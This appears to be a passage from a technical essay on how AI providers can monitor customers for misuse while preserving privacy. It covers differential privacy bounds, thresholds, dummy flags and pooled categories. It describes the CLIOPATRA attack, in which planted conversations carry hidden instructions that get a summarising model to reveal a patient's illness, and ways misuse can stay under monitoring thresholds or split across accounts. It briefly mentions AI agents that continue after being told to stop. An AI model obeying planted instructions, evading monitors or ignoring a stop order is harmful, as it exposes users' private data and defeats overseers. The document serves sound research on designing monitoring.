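AI companies already publish aggregate reports on how people use their models, though mostly about topics rather than flags. Anthropic's *Clio*, from 2024, groups millions of conversations by subject and publishes a short summary of each group. It has no formal privacy guarantee. Instead, according to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), one language model extracts each conversation's topic without personal details, the system discards small groups, and another model checks the summaries for anything private.

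Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of the system that contained invented medical conversations. The attacker knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to be grouped with the patient's. If a group needed 50 conversations to appear in the output, the attacker would plant 49, so that the group would appear only if the patient's conversation had joined it. The planted text also contained hidden instructions for the summarising model to reveal the patient's details. The attack extracted the illness in up to 65% of cases, and its answers were almost always right.

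Anthropic replied with comments on how realistic the attack was and a list of protections it was exploring. In August 2026 it began a pilot that gave outside researchers access to Clio, by then called Anthropic Insights, and reported that independent testers had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the test did not consider that a researcher, or someone the researcher knows, might plant conversations. Planting conversations would not defeat differential privacy in this way, because the guarantee limits how much the patient's conversation can affect the output, whatever the other records contain.

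Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system of this kind with differential privacy. It groups conversations by a private method, adds whole-number Laplace noise to each group's size and keyword counts, and writes each summary from the keywords alone. The noise removed a lot of detail. The system captured 72% of the topics found by a comparable system without privacy protection when its separate budgets added up to an ε of 17, but only 8% when the total was 5. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300.

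An AI judge preferred the surviving summaries to the unprotected ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared. Rare topics seem the most likely to have been lost, which would be a serious fault in a safety report, where rare categories may matter most. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover such categories by asking a language model to suggest ones that the noise may have hidden. It then publishes an artificial table with statistics similar to those of the real one, which an analyst can query repeatedly without using more of the privacy budget. On one set of real conversations, it answered factual questions correctly about 13 percentage points more often than the best earlier method.

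With enough data, the noise can have very little effect on the results. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied *Urania* to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. All their published statistics together have an ε of at most 0.04. They still found about 800 groups, although the noise prevented exact comparisons of how people worded their requests. They also took a random sample of conversations, which strengthens the guarantee because an observer cannot be sure that any particular conversation was included.

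The protected unit in both *Urania* and the Gemini study is one conversation, and Liu and colleagues list protection for all of a user's conversations as an open problem. Even at ε = 0.04 per conversation, a project that involved 252 conversations would have a guarantee of only about ε = 10.

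## Proofs about the limits of hiding a project while detecting misuse

In the invented example, noise that hides the drug company's 252-flag virology project also hides a misuse campaign of the same size. The same is true of any differentially private report, whatever its design. A short proof shows exactly how much detection the provider must give up. Several ways around this result exist, but all have drawbacks.

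### The testing bound

Suppose the provider decides from each report whether to raise an alarm, using any rule it likes. The rule's false-alarm rate, $\alpha$, is the probability of an alarm when the company's records contain only ordinary flags. Its detection power is the probability of an alarm when the records also contain flags from a misuse campaign.

If the campaign is no larger than the protected unit, the records with and without it are one of the pairs that differential privacy covers. The reports that raise an alarm are one possible set $S$ in the definition. An alarm can therefore be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with the campaign as without it:

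$$\text{power} \le e^{\varepsilon}\alpha.$$

The reports that raise no alarm are another possible set. Without the campaign, the provider stays silent with probability $1-\alpha$. This can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability of silence with the campaign, which is $1-\text{power}$. Rearranging gives a second limit:

$$\text{power} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\alpha).$$

The lower of the two limits applies. Ordinary variation in the company's flags does not loosen either limit, because both hold for every possible set of ordinary flags and therefore for the average over those sets.

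*A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (Wasserman and Zhou, 2008) proved the first limit. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) showed that the two limits together are equivalent to the definition of differential privacy. A method that let the provider exceed either limit for some protected unit would therefore not be differentially private. In the looser version of the definition, which adds a parameter δ, the upper limit on power rises by at most δ.

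Wasserman and Zhou imagined someone trying to work out which of two people was in a database, and they counted it as a success that such a test would do hardly better than chance. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) explains that a statistician normally tries to make both kinds of error small, while privacy requires an adversary's errors to be large. A provider looking for misuse is in the adversary's position, and the same mathematics applies whatever the provider's motives.

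| ε | Highest possible power at a 1% false-alarm rate | Highest possible power at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 15% |

The first limit produces every figure except the 99%. At ε = 5 it would allow a power of 148%, which is impossible, so the 99% comes from the second limit. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies these ideas to the 2020 US census, combines the two limits in one formula.

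A provider that ignored the reports and investigated 1% of its customers at random would catch 1% of campaigns, so a power of 2.7% is only a very small improvement on that. The right-hand column may be more realistic for a large provider, because with 10,000 innocent customers, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 100 false alarms every reporting period.

Accepting more false alarms does not help much. To catch nine campaigns in ten at ε = 1, the provider would have to raise an alarm about at least 73% of innocent companies.

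The low ceilings of 2.7% and 20% are not a result of loose mathematics, because Laplace noise would let the provider reach them if it knew exactly how many ordinary flags to expect. At ε = 5 it would reach 83%, short of the 99% ceiling. But at ε = 5 the company has lost most of its protection, since an observer's confidence that the virology project exists could rise from 1% to 60%.

### When the burst is larger than the protected unit

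The bound limits detection only when the guarantee covers the whole campaign. If it covers something smaller, such as a single flag, the ceiling rises quickly with the number of flags in a burst. Suppose the company protects each flag at ε = 0.1. Three flags together then have a guarantee of ε = 0.3. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the provider could detect them at most 1.3% of the time. The ceiling is 3.3% for 12 flags, 20% for 30 and 99% for 50, and there is effectively none for 252.

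A company could therefore protect single flags and accept that its projects will be visible. This suits a provider that is mainly worried about large campaigns, but it also helps a careful attacker who sets off only three flags.

How well privacy for users hides a project depends on how many people produce its flags. In the earlier example, one virologist set off 189 of the project's 252 flags. Laplace noise that hid that person at ε = 1 would hide the whole project almost as well, at about ε = 1.3. If 21 people had each set off 12 flags, noise that hid any one of them at ε = 1 would leave the project with ε = 21, and the provider could easily detect it. Privacy for users therefore hides small teams much better than large ones. It also hides a lone employee who is misusing the model, one of the cases a provider most needs to catch.

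Repeated reports weaken the limit in a similar way. Suppose the company sends a report every day and protects only that day's share of the project, at ε = 1. On any one day, the provider's power can't exceed 2.7% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Kairouz and colleagues derived a formula for the exact worst-case privacy loss from a series of such reports. By that formula, the ceiling on power rises to 98% after 21 days.

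### Privacy for the innocent only

A more direct way to avoid the bound is to give wrongdoers no privacy guarantee. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) divides a population into a protected group and a targeted group, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease. The private data are each person's contacts. An agency knows all the contacts but does not know who belongs to which group. It can determine a person's group by investigating them, for example through surveillance or a medical test, but it can carry out only a limited number of investigations.

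Protected differential privacy uses the same formula as ordinary differential privacy but applies it to fewer pairs of records. Two networks form a pair only if the same people are targets in both and the networks differ in the contacts of one protected person. The testing bound therefore does not limit how well the agency can detect targets. The guarantee also does not hide which group anyone belongs to.

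The search starts from a known target. The agency investigates everyone in contact with that person, then everyone in contact with any new targets, and so on until it finds no more. Next, it scores the people it has not investigated by how many contacts they share with the known targets. It adds Laplace noise to the scores and investigates the highest scorers until it finds a new target, whose contacts it can then investigate.

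Only the scoring causes privacy loss. Following contacts causes none because the agency checks every contact of each known target and publishes only the targets, so a protected person's other contacts don't affect the published list. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding $k$ separate groups of targets causes a total privacy loss of $(k-1)\varepsilon$, however many people the agency investigates.

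They tested the search on a network of 235,710 film actors, linked by the films they had appeared in together, with simulated targets. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ for protected people stayed below 2 throughout. When most of the targets belonged to one large group, the private search found almost as many as a search without noise. The gap was larger when there were several sizeable groups. When all the groups were small, both searches found few targets. The method may therefore work poorly for AI monitoring, because a rogue employee may have no contact with other wrongdoers. AI providers would also need a substitute for the contact network, such as links based on shared credentials or similar requests.

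The method also depends on someone deciding who is protected. Kearns and colleagues allow law, policy or choice to define the two groups, and the agency then investigates to determine which group a person belongs to. The drug company's equivalent would be reading the flagged conversations, which content-free monitoring is meant to avoid. Kearns and colleagues also treat a person's status as fixed, but an employee can do honest research for years and then misuse the model.

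A more basic difficulty is that the agency sees everyone's contacts, so the guarantee protects people only from outsiders who learn whom the agency acted against. In the drug company's case, the provider would take the agency's role and see all 252 flags. Protected differential privacy could stop a rival from working out the project from the provider's public enforcement decisions, but the company's main worry is the provider itself.

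### Less privacy for unusual records

A method can look for unusual records instead of trying to determine who is innocent. *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) begins with a result closely related to the testing bound. Suppose adding one record changes the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the data contain a particular anomaly. Any differentially private method must then have an error probability of at least $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ in at least one of the two cases, with the record or without it. This minimum is 27% at ε = 1 and 44% at ε = 0.25.

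A record is anomalous if at most a certain number of records, including itself, lie within a certain distance of it. The designer chooses both the number and the distance. A record is "sensitive" if it is normal, or would become normal after someone added or removed up to $k$ records. Sensitive records get the full differential privacy guarantee. For records further from normal, the guarantee weakens gradually as they become more unusual.

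Suppose a record counts as anomalous when there are at most 20 records nearby, and $k$ is 2. At ε = 1, the best differentially private method would give the wrong answer 27% of the time about a unique record with ten records nearby. The formula in Asif and colleagues' paper gives their method an error rate of about 1 in 30,000 for the same record. Their method is more accurate only because it gives that record less privacy.

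This exchange works well when an unusual record usually indicates wrongdoing. Asif and colleagues give bank fraud as an example and note that European privacy law allows a person to lose privacy over illegal activity. But legal activity can also produce an unusual record. If the provider compared companies by their biology flags, the invented company's jump from 4 flags a day to 16 would look just as anomalous as the same jump caused by a weapons campaign.

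The method would also protect the company least when it most wanted protection, which is when it had started a project before its rivals. It would then be alone in its region of the data, and the method would identify it with very little error. If dozens of drug companies were working on the same virus, their flag counts would be similar and each would get the full guarantee.

Asif and colleagues assume that a trusted party holds all the exact records, though they suggest that the data owners could replace that party with a joint cryptographic computation. *DPOAD* (2022) describes an arrangement closer to that of a customer and a provider. The data owners add the noise themselves and send several noisy versions of their data to an outside analyst. They then use the analyst's anomaly scores to choose a new sensitivity, which reduces privacy for anomalies but preserves it for normal records.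 A company that used this method for flags would keep its exact counts to itself, but its unusual project would still lose protection.

### Letting the customer judge

Someone who reads the flagged conversations can often tell a vaccine project from a weapons campaign even when no calculation with the flag counts could. The company's own reviewers have an advantage because they can ask the virologist about an alarming question or check whether a biosafety committee approved the experiment. They may also be the only people allowed to see the material.

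Suppose the reviewers read every flag and send the provider one word every three weeks, "misuse" or "none". If they never make a mistake, they send "none" whether or not the virology project exists. The project then has perfect protection (ε = 0), and the provider still learns about every misuse campaign that sets off a flag. This does not contradict the testing bound, because this scheme protects only lawful work.

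Kearns and colleagues noticed the same solution for their network. An agency that investigated everyone would not need the private contacts, so it could find every target at ε = 0. They rejected this as too expensive and hard to justify for a whole population. Checking everything is much more practical for a company with 336 flags to read in three weeks.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and those mistakes would reveal some information about whether the project is under way. If reviewers mistook one lawful flag in a thousand for misuse, they would wrongly send "misuse" after about 8% of ordinary three-week periods. During the project, they would do so after 29% of periods, because they would have four times as many flags to misjudge. A "misuse" report would then be about 3.5 times as likely with the project as without it, which is weak evidence compared with the exact counts.

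This protection works only if the provider receives the verdict instead of the flags. If it also gets an alert for each detection, as Anthropic apparently does under EFS, it can count the alerts whatever the reviewers decide. A regulated firm under EFS also has to find people to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security observes. At a small biotechnology company, the only people able to judge a virology conversation might be the ones who wrote it.

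The main objection is that a company whose managers were running a weapons campaign would send "none" every time, so the provider's detection power would be zero. An honest company might also keep quiet about a rogue employee, for fear of bad publicity or losing access to the model. If reviewers recognise 90% of campaigns and the company reports 80% of those, detection power is 72%. Better classifiers would not reduce the 20% of recognised campaigns that the company conceals.

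The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require a customer to tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse of its access. They also ask for reporting channels, controls against insider threats, and a named person who oversees access and watches for such threats. These measures should help against a rogue employee, especially one who does not control the reporting.

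The same terms may also discourage reporting. OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's access without a refund if it thinks safety requires it. The customer must also cover certain third-party claims arising from use that breaches the terms. A manager who discovered misuse unknown outside the company would have to weigh a duty to report it against the risk of losing a tool the whole laboratory depended on. A promise not to punish customers who reported promptly might produce more reports, though it would also benefit careless customers.

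An independent auditor could check some of the reviewers' decisions. If the auditor read a random 5% of flagged conversations, a campaign with 252 flags would almost certainly appear in the sample, while one with three flags would appear only 14% of the time. The company would have to let an outsider read a small amount of confidential text, but the auditor could report to the provider without passing any of it on.

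### Declaring the work in advance

The company could also tell the provider about the virology project before it starts. The flags would then no longer reveal that the project exists, and the provider could expect 16 flags a day instead of 4, so the project wouldn't set off alarms.

But the higher baseline makes misuse harder to notice. Suppose a misuse campaign adds 12 flags a day and the provider sets its alarm to go off on just under 1% of ordinary days. Under a Poisson model, the alarm would go off on 96% of the campaign's days if the baseline were 4 flags a day, but on only 60% if it were 16. Combining counts from several days would make up for much of this loss. A dishonest company could also declare a lawful project as cover, which is one reason for a provider to vet companies before accepting their declarations.

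In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had programmes that could serve as such a declaration, although the companies set them up to control access to dangerous capabilities, not to protect privacy. OpenAI offers its general models to vetted biology organisations through its Trusted Access programme. Its specialised model for biology and drug discovery, described in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets researchers apply to use the model described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

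Some companies have little choice about making the declaration. *Expanding support for scientists*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, says that the company's Fable models will continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development. A drug company that wants to use Anthropic's most capable models for this work therefore has to identify itself and apply. Once it has applied, it loses little more privacy by letting Anthropic use the application to interpret its flags.

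The application can disclose a lot. OpenAI asks for the organisation's identity and intended uses, and it can ask for more documents at any time during the access period. The customer must report any material change to what it submitted, and giving false information is a breach of contract. If starting work on a new virus counted as a material change, the company would have to describe the project in writing at about the time it began. With only a burst of flags, the provider would have to infer the date and guess the subject. A court or an intruder would also understand the application more easily than a table of flag counts.

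A vaguer application would disclose less. OpenAI's list of acceptable work includes broad descriptions such as therapeutic and vaccine development, which may reveal no more about a drug company than its website does. But the flags would then still reveal the timing of the virology project. A declaration makes the flags less informative only to the extent that it discloses the same facts.

Providers also keep monitoring declared customers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives approved institutions more detailed answers on subjects that could be used for good or harm, but OpenAI still monitors them closely for abuse. Anthropic applies its 30-day retention rule to Mythos 5.2 by default. Eligible customers in its cyber programme who already have ZDR can keep it until EFS is available, but Anthropic does not mention a similar exception for life scientists. A virology laboratory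 that joined before it could use EFS might therefore have to let Anthropic retain the text of its conversations for 30 days.

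## Batching, delay, thresholds, dummy flags and coarse categories

A company that doesn't want to declare its virology project or add Laplace noise to its flag counts has simpler options. It can send flags in weekly batches, withhold them until their number reaches a threshold, mix in dummy flags or use broader categories. Each option hides some information from some observers, but it doesn't always hide what the company needs to keep from a particular observer.

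All of these measures depend on the provider having no other record of the flags. EFS probably runs alongside Anthropic's older checks on single requests. If those checks still report every flag as it occurs, batching EFS's flags weekly would hide nothing from Anthropic.

### Weekly totals

Suppose the invented drug company sends only its count of biology flags for the past seven days, every Sunday night. The provider no longer sees the hour or weekday of each flag, so it can't tell when the virologists eat lunch, which time zone they work in or whether a script runs overnight.

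The project itself is easier to see in a weekly total than in a single day's count. On one day it adds 12 flags to a count whose standard deviation is 2. Over a week it adds 84, while the standard deviation grows only to 5.3 because the random daily variations partly cancel out. The project's extra flags therefore go from 6 standard deviations to almost 16. A provider with daily counts could add them up itself, so weekly reporting gives it no new information, but still leaves it with the most revealing figure.

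Weekly totals don't even hide the starting date very well. If the project began on a Wednesday morning, the first report would contain about 60 extra flags and the next two about 84 each. Since 84 flags a week is 12 a day, an observer could conclude that the work began about five days before the first report. Random variation would typically make this estimate wrong by about a day. The estimate would be worse if the project built up gradually, as many real ones probably do.

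Batching flags into weekly reports delays detection. A burst that starts at a random time waits 3.5 days on average for the next report, and that report may not be conclusive. If the project began on a Sunday, it would add only 12 flags to that week's total, which the provider could easily dismiss as chance, and the next report would be a week away. The delay matters little for a campaign that lasts months, but a great deal for a stolen password, which a thief can start using within minutes.

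Sending a batch whenever 28 flags had accumulated would be a poor alternative. Batches would normally go out about once a week, but about every 42 hours during the project, so even a network eavesdropper who couldn't open them would notice the change. Waiting for batches to fill also causes long delays when traffic is light, and four flags a day is very light. *Studying the anonymity trilemma with a discrete-event mix network simulator* (Piotrowska, 2021) found such delays in networks that forward messages this way.

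### Randomising the uploads

*DP-Sync* (Wang, Bater and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more careful scheme. Its example is a building whose sensors back up each event to an encrypted database. The building's administrator hosts the database and can't read the records, but sees three of them arrive ten seconds apart just after somebody walks in. If only the third floor has three sensors a ten-second walk apart, the administrator knows where the person went.

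The owner of the data could prevent this by uploading one record every minute, with a dummy whenever nothing had happened, but most of the data might then be useless. *DP-Sync* offers two compromises. DP-Timer uploads at fixed intervals but disguises the number of new records. It counts them, adds Laplace noise and sends that many, using dummies to make up a shortfall and holding back any surplus. DP-ANT disguises the timing as well. It uploads when the number of new records reaches a threshold, and it adds noise to both the count and the threshold so that the upload time doesn't show exactly when the last record arrived. Both methods also send a fixed number of records at long, regular intervals so that the backlog can't grow without limit.

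Wang and colleagues tested the methods at ε = 0.5 on a month of New York taxi journeys, about 18,000 records spread over 43,200 minutes. The ranges in the table cover two database systems.

| Method | Average number of records waiting | Extra data from dummies |
|---|---|---|
| Upload immediately | 0 | None |
| DP-Timer, every 30 minutes | 11 | 4–5% |
| DP-ANT, at about 15 records | 3–5 | 9–12% |
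| Upload every minute, with dummies | 0 | 134% |

The paper's text reports at most 6% extra data for both private methods, which doesn't match its detailed results for DP-ANT. Even 12% is much less extra data than a dummy for every idle minute would add.

The delay would be much longer for flags. A taxi record arrived about every 2.3 minutes, so a backlog of 11 records was about 26 minutes' worth. At the drug company's ordinary rate, 11 waiting flags would be almost three days' worth. The noise is counted in records rather than minutes, so rarer events take longer to hide.

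*DP-Sync* also protects only one record at a time, so it does little to hide a burst of flags. An ε of 0.5 for one flag could become 126 for the project's 252 flags together. If the company ran DP-Timer once a week, the noise would have a standard deviation of 2.8, too small to hide the 84 flags the project added.

The protection also depends on who is watching. In *DP-Sync*, an untrusted server stores the records and a trusted analyst reads them. In a flag system, the cloud operator would be in the server's position and would see only the disguised uploads. The provider would be in the analyst's position. Because it has to read the flags to act on them, it could discard the dummies, and if each real flag carried its original time, the provider would also know exactly when that flag occurred.

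### Delay, cover traffic and anonymity

The use of delay and dummies to hide communication goes back to *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (Chaum, 1981). Chaum proposed a computer called a mix, which collects a batch of encrypted messages of equal size, removes a layer of encryption from each and sends them on in a different order. Someone watching the mix can't match incoming messages with outgoing ones. To hide how many messages each person sends, everyone supplies the same number to every batch, adding dummies if they have too few real messages. Later researchers call these dummies cover traffic.

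Chaum also suggested a less demanding version in which each person adds a random number of dummies, but warned that such shortcuts might allow statistical attacks. Simple averaging would be enough to expose the drug company's project, because the number of dummies would vary from day to day while the project would add 12 flags every day.

In 2018 Das and colleagues proved that a network can't combine strong anonymity, short delays and little cover traffic. *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (Kuhn, Kitzing and Strufe, 2020) explains the proof of this "trilemma" with the example of an observer who knows that one of two people sent a certain message, and knows the longest time the network can take to deliver it. If one of them sent nothing within that time before the message arrived, the other must be the sender. Longer delays and more dummy messages make it more likely that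 both people sent something in that period, in which case the observer can't rule either of them out this way.

In the simplest version of the result, time passes in rounds. If a message takes at most $\ell$ rounds to arrive, and each person sends a dummy in any round with probability $\beta$, strong anonymity is impossible when, roughly,

$$2(\ell - 1)\beta < 1.$$

If messages must arrive within two rounds, each person therefore has to send a dummy in at least half of all rounds. If messages can take eight rounds, sending a dummy in one round in fourteen could be enough. Das, Meiser and colleagues (2020) later showed in *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* that people who coordinate their dummies can get better anonymity than the original result predicts, but concluded that coordination alone is not enough.

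The drug company wants to hide how many flags it has. The trilemma is instead about who sent a message, which a provider that enforces its rules account by account has to know. Kuhn and colleagues describe a separate limit for hiding counts. An observer who counts all the real messages a network delivers knows that anyone who sent fewer than that number didn't send them all. To reveal nothing about any sender, everyone must send at least as many messages, including dummies, as the total number of real messages the network delivers.

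With 500 companies and 4 flags a day each, every company would send 2,000 messages a day, and 998,000 of the million total would be dummies. Longer delays would not reduce the number of dummies, because the observer compares totals and doesn't need to know when anything was sent.

The requirement is so high because it allows for a single company having set off every flag. Kuhn and colleagues argue that several assumptions behind such limits are unlikely to hold in practice. If everyone accepted that no company ever sets off more than 30 flags a day, each company would need to send only 30 messages a day, which is manageable.

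In many anonymity networks, users' real messages help hide one another. Piotrowska, whose employer Nym runs such a network, found in simulations of Nym's design that less cover traffic was needed to reach a fixed level of anonymity as the number of users grew. Flags don't benefit from this as long as each one carries an account identifier, because the provider can separate one drug company's flags from another's.

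### Silence below a threshold

Suppose the company sends nothing unless it has had more than 60 biology flags in a week. An ordinary week averages 28 flags and would exceed 60 by chance about once in 20 million weeks. An observer therefore gets no baseline rate and can't detect holidays or small changes in the company's work.

A full week of the virology project averages 112 flags and would almost always exceed the threshold. The company would send no reports for years and then about three in a row, so the threshold would fail to hide the project that the company wanted to keep secret. A smaller project that added 4 flags a day would exceed the threshold in only 27% of weeks, but over three full weeks it would still have a 61% chance of causing at least one report.

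If the report gives the exact count, the provider learns the size of the project. If it gives only "more than 60", the provider can't distinguish a project that adds 12 flags a day from one that adds 100, but can still tell how long the project lasts from the number of consecutive reports.

Someone who knew the threshold could also stay under it. An employee who set off 15 extra flags a week while misusing the model would have about a 0.6% chance of triggering a report in any one week. An outsider could split the misuse among several customers' accounts. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that only a wider view can reveal, and a threshold for each account would make such coordination harder to see. A sensible design would let a high-severity flag through at once, even if there were only 27 others that week, and accept that this would reveal more.

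If the provider counts the flags, it knows the total before the threshold applies, but if the customer counts them, it can stay below the threshold by falsely reporting 59. A cryptographic method avoids both problems, and Apple planned to use it on a very large scale in 2021.

### Apple's photo-scanning design

Apple wanted to find known child sexual abuse images among photos people uploaded to iCloud. For each photo, the phone would create an encrypted record called a safety voucher. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* explains that neither the phone nor its owner would learn whether a photo matched the list of known images, and that Apple could not interpret the vouchers until an account passed a threshold number of matches. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reports an initial threshold of 30.

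According to Pinkas in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, each voucher had two layers of encryption. Apple's server could open the outer layer only if the photo matched. It would then find one share of a key that opened the inner layers of all that user's matching vouchers. The server needed at least 30 shares to reconstruct the key.

The method is called threshold secret sharing. With a threshold of two, for example, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each share is another point on that line. A line through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one share reveals nothing about the key. Two shares fix the line and therefore the key. A threshold of 30 works the same way, with a curve that 30 points determine.

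This left a leak much like the one in flag counts. The server could open the outer layer of every match, so it could count an account's matches even below the threshold, as Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) points out. To obscure the count, Apple's design had each phone upload a random number of synthetic matches. TidBITS's *FAQ about Apple's Expanded Protections for Children* describes a synthetic voucher as one that always registers as a match but contains dummy data and a random value instead of a share of the key. If the server counted nine matches, they could all be synthetic, and synthetic matches would not help reconstruct the key.

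TidBITS also suggests that a count alone might be worse than no information, because Apple would know that someone had, say, five matches but could not check whether they were mistakes. A provider that receives flags without text is always in this position.

Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* objects that Apple's paper promised synthetic matches would leave the server with "some uncertainty" about the number of real matches but never said how much. Apple's paper also didn't explain how a phone would choose its synthetic matches. These omissions matter because if a phone produced about five synthetic matches on average and the server counted 20, most of the 20 would almost certainly be real.

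The larger objection was to scanning private photos at all. Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worried that governments could use the system for mass surveillance, and New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) was also critical. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022 without launching it, so there is no evidence of how well the synthetic matches would have worked in practice.

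A threshold also makes more sense for known images than for biology flags. An innocent image match is usually an error, and 30 separate errors in one person's photos would be very unlikely, so raising the threshold screens out errors. It doesn't screen out lawful biology work, because a single project, such as vaccine research, can cause 60 flags in a week.

On the other hand, a flag system could hide the count below the threshold better than Apple's could. According to Apple, the phone had no access to match results, so it could not adjust the number of synthetic matches to the number of real ones. The customer sees its own alerts in full under EFS and PSP, so the drug company could top up every ordinary week to exactly 60 flags, for example by adding 32 synthetic flags to 28 real ones, and the provider would learn nothing about the real number. But a dishonest customer could send synthetic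 flags in place of real ones, so the provider would probably want its own software to do the topping up, inside hardware that the customer couldn't tamper with.

### Fixed-size reports and dummy flags

Hiding flags from a network eavesdropper is much easier than hiding them from the provider. Suppose the company sends the provider one encrypted message every midnight, always the same size, with room for 30 flags. The provider decrypts it, ignores the blank spaces and reads every flag in full detail. The eavesdropper sees a message of the same size every night, whether it contains 4 flags, 16 or none.

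The provider still gets all the information, at most a day late, and more frequent messages can shorten that delay. If each flag took 100 bytes, a message with room for 30 would be 3 kilobytes. Sending one every minute would use about 4 megabytes a day, roughly the size of one photo, so a company can hide its flags from an eavesdropper at practically no cost.

Random padding worked much less well when McDonald and Bar Or tried it on encrypted conversations, because the random amounts left the underlying pattern in place. Sending messages of a constant size at a constant interval removes the pattern. This is hard for a chat service, where answers vary greatly in length and people are waiting for them, but flag reports are small and can be delayed.

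With an average of 16 flags a day, the midnight message would be too small to fit them all on about one project day in 1,800, or more often if flags came in clusters. The surplus would have to wait until the next night, because a larger message would reveal to the eavesdropper that something had happened. An urgent alert sent outside the schedule would also reveal this, which is the main reason to prefer a message every minute to one every night.

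A cloud operator that runs the scanner can still see the flags before the software packs them into a message, and the provider can still read the message because it has the key. To hide the count from the provider, the company needs dummy flags that the provider can't distinguish from real ones.

Suppose the company tops up its biology flags to exactly 30 a day in this way. The provider then sees 30 flags every day before, during and after the project. This hides the project's start, size and end, but it also hides those of any misuse campaign that keeps the total under 30. By the previous section's proof, this is unavoidable. The two uses of dummies differ only in whether the provider can remove them.

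Dummies also make the real flags less useful. In an ordinary period 26 of the 30 daily flags would be fictional, so the provider could not take any single flag very seriously. If it asked about a dummy, the company would have to admit that the flag was fictional or make up a story. A company with something to hide could say that every awkward flag was a dummy, and the provider could not prove otherwise without a record of which flags were real.

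A third party could keep that record. Chaum suggested that people first send their messages through a mix they trust to know how many are real. That mix could then discard the dummies. An independent auditor could similarly watch the real number of flags and contact the provider only if it found a reason to. The company would have to trust the auditor with the information it had hidden from the provider, and the provider would have to trust the auditor's judgement.

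### Coarse categories

The company could make the label vaguer without changing the number or timing of its flags. Suppose it also sets off 96 flags a day in other categories, such as cyber and chemistry, and reports all 100 under one heading, "potential harm". The project still adds 12 flags a day, but the standard deviation of the daily count rises from 2 to 10.

| Period | Burst in biology flags alone | Burst in the pooled count |
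|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6 standard deviations | 1.2 |
| 1 week | 16 | 3.2 |
| 21 days | 27 | 5.5 |

Pooling makes the burst five times harder to see over any period, because the pool contains 25 times as many ordinary flags and their total varies five times as much. The provider could make up for this by waiting, but it would need 25 days of pooled counts to see a burst as clearly as in one day of biology flags, and the project lasts only 21 days.

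The figure of 5.5 standard deviations probably overstates how visible the project would be. Biology flags alone rise fourfold during the project, which would be hard to attribute to other causes, but the pooled count rises by only 12%, which a slightly busier month or a small change to a classifier could also produce. The other flags also probably vary more than the calculation assumes. If a team testing software sometimes set off dozens of cyber flags in an afternoon, so that the variance of the pooled count was three times its average, the project's increase over the 21 days would be only 3.2 standard deviations.

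Even a provider that noticed the rise would not know its cause, so pooling hides what the project is about better than it hides that the project exists. Adding 96 random dummy flags a day would hide the burst about as well as pooling with 96 real flags from other departments. But pooling involves no false reports, which makes it easier to defend to a provider or a court.

Broad severity bands can similarly hide a change in the work. If a classifier scores flags from 1 to 10 and the provider sees only "low" (1 to 5) and "high" (6 to 10), a project whose average score moves from 2 to 4 will look much the same. But a change from 5 to 6 would cross the boundary and look larger than it was. A company near the boundary would be better off if the provider saw the exact score.

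### Customers in one field

Pooling hides little when there are few other flags to pool with. A small biotechnology company that works only on viruses might set off 4 biology flags and 1 other flag on an average day. Its pooled daily count would have a standard deviation of 2.2, and a project that added 12 flags a day would stand out by 5.4 standard deviations on the first day, almost as clearly as without pooling.

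The label would also hide little. An observer who reads "potential harm" next to the name of a virology company will assume that the flag is about virology, and will usually be right. A vague label hides the subject only among those the customer might plausibly be working on, so it is most useful to a university or a large conglomerate and least useful to a specialist firm, whose most valuable secret may be the existence of one new project.

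If the provider pooled only closely related subjects, such as biology and chemistry, a drug company would gain almost no privacy, because it probably works in both. Pooling biology with cyber would protect the company better, but would make less sense to the people who respond to the flags.

### What the provider can no longer choose

A provider uses a flag's category to decide how to respond. If the category is "stolen credentials", the provider can cancel the stolen key. If it is "biology", the provider can send the alert to a biology expert, check whether the customer has declared such work, or restrict the model's answers on that subject without affecting the rest of the account. If the category is only "potential harm", the provider can do none of these things. It can ask the customer what happened or act against the whole account, which would also penalize employees who had nothing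 to do with the flagged activity.

Some risks also need a faster response than others. OpenAI wants PSP to detect AI agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop, and such an agent may need stopping within seconds. A suspicious research question can usually wait until somebody has spoken to the customer. If both get the same label, the provider must either treat every flag as an emergency or risk responding too slowly to a real emergency.

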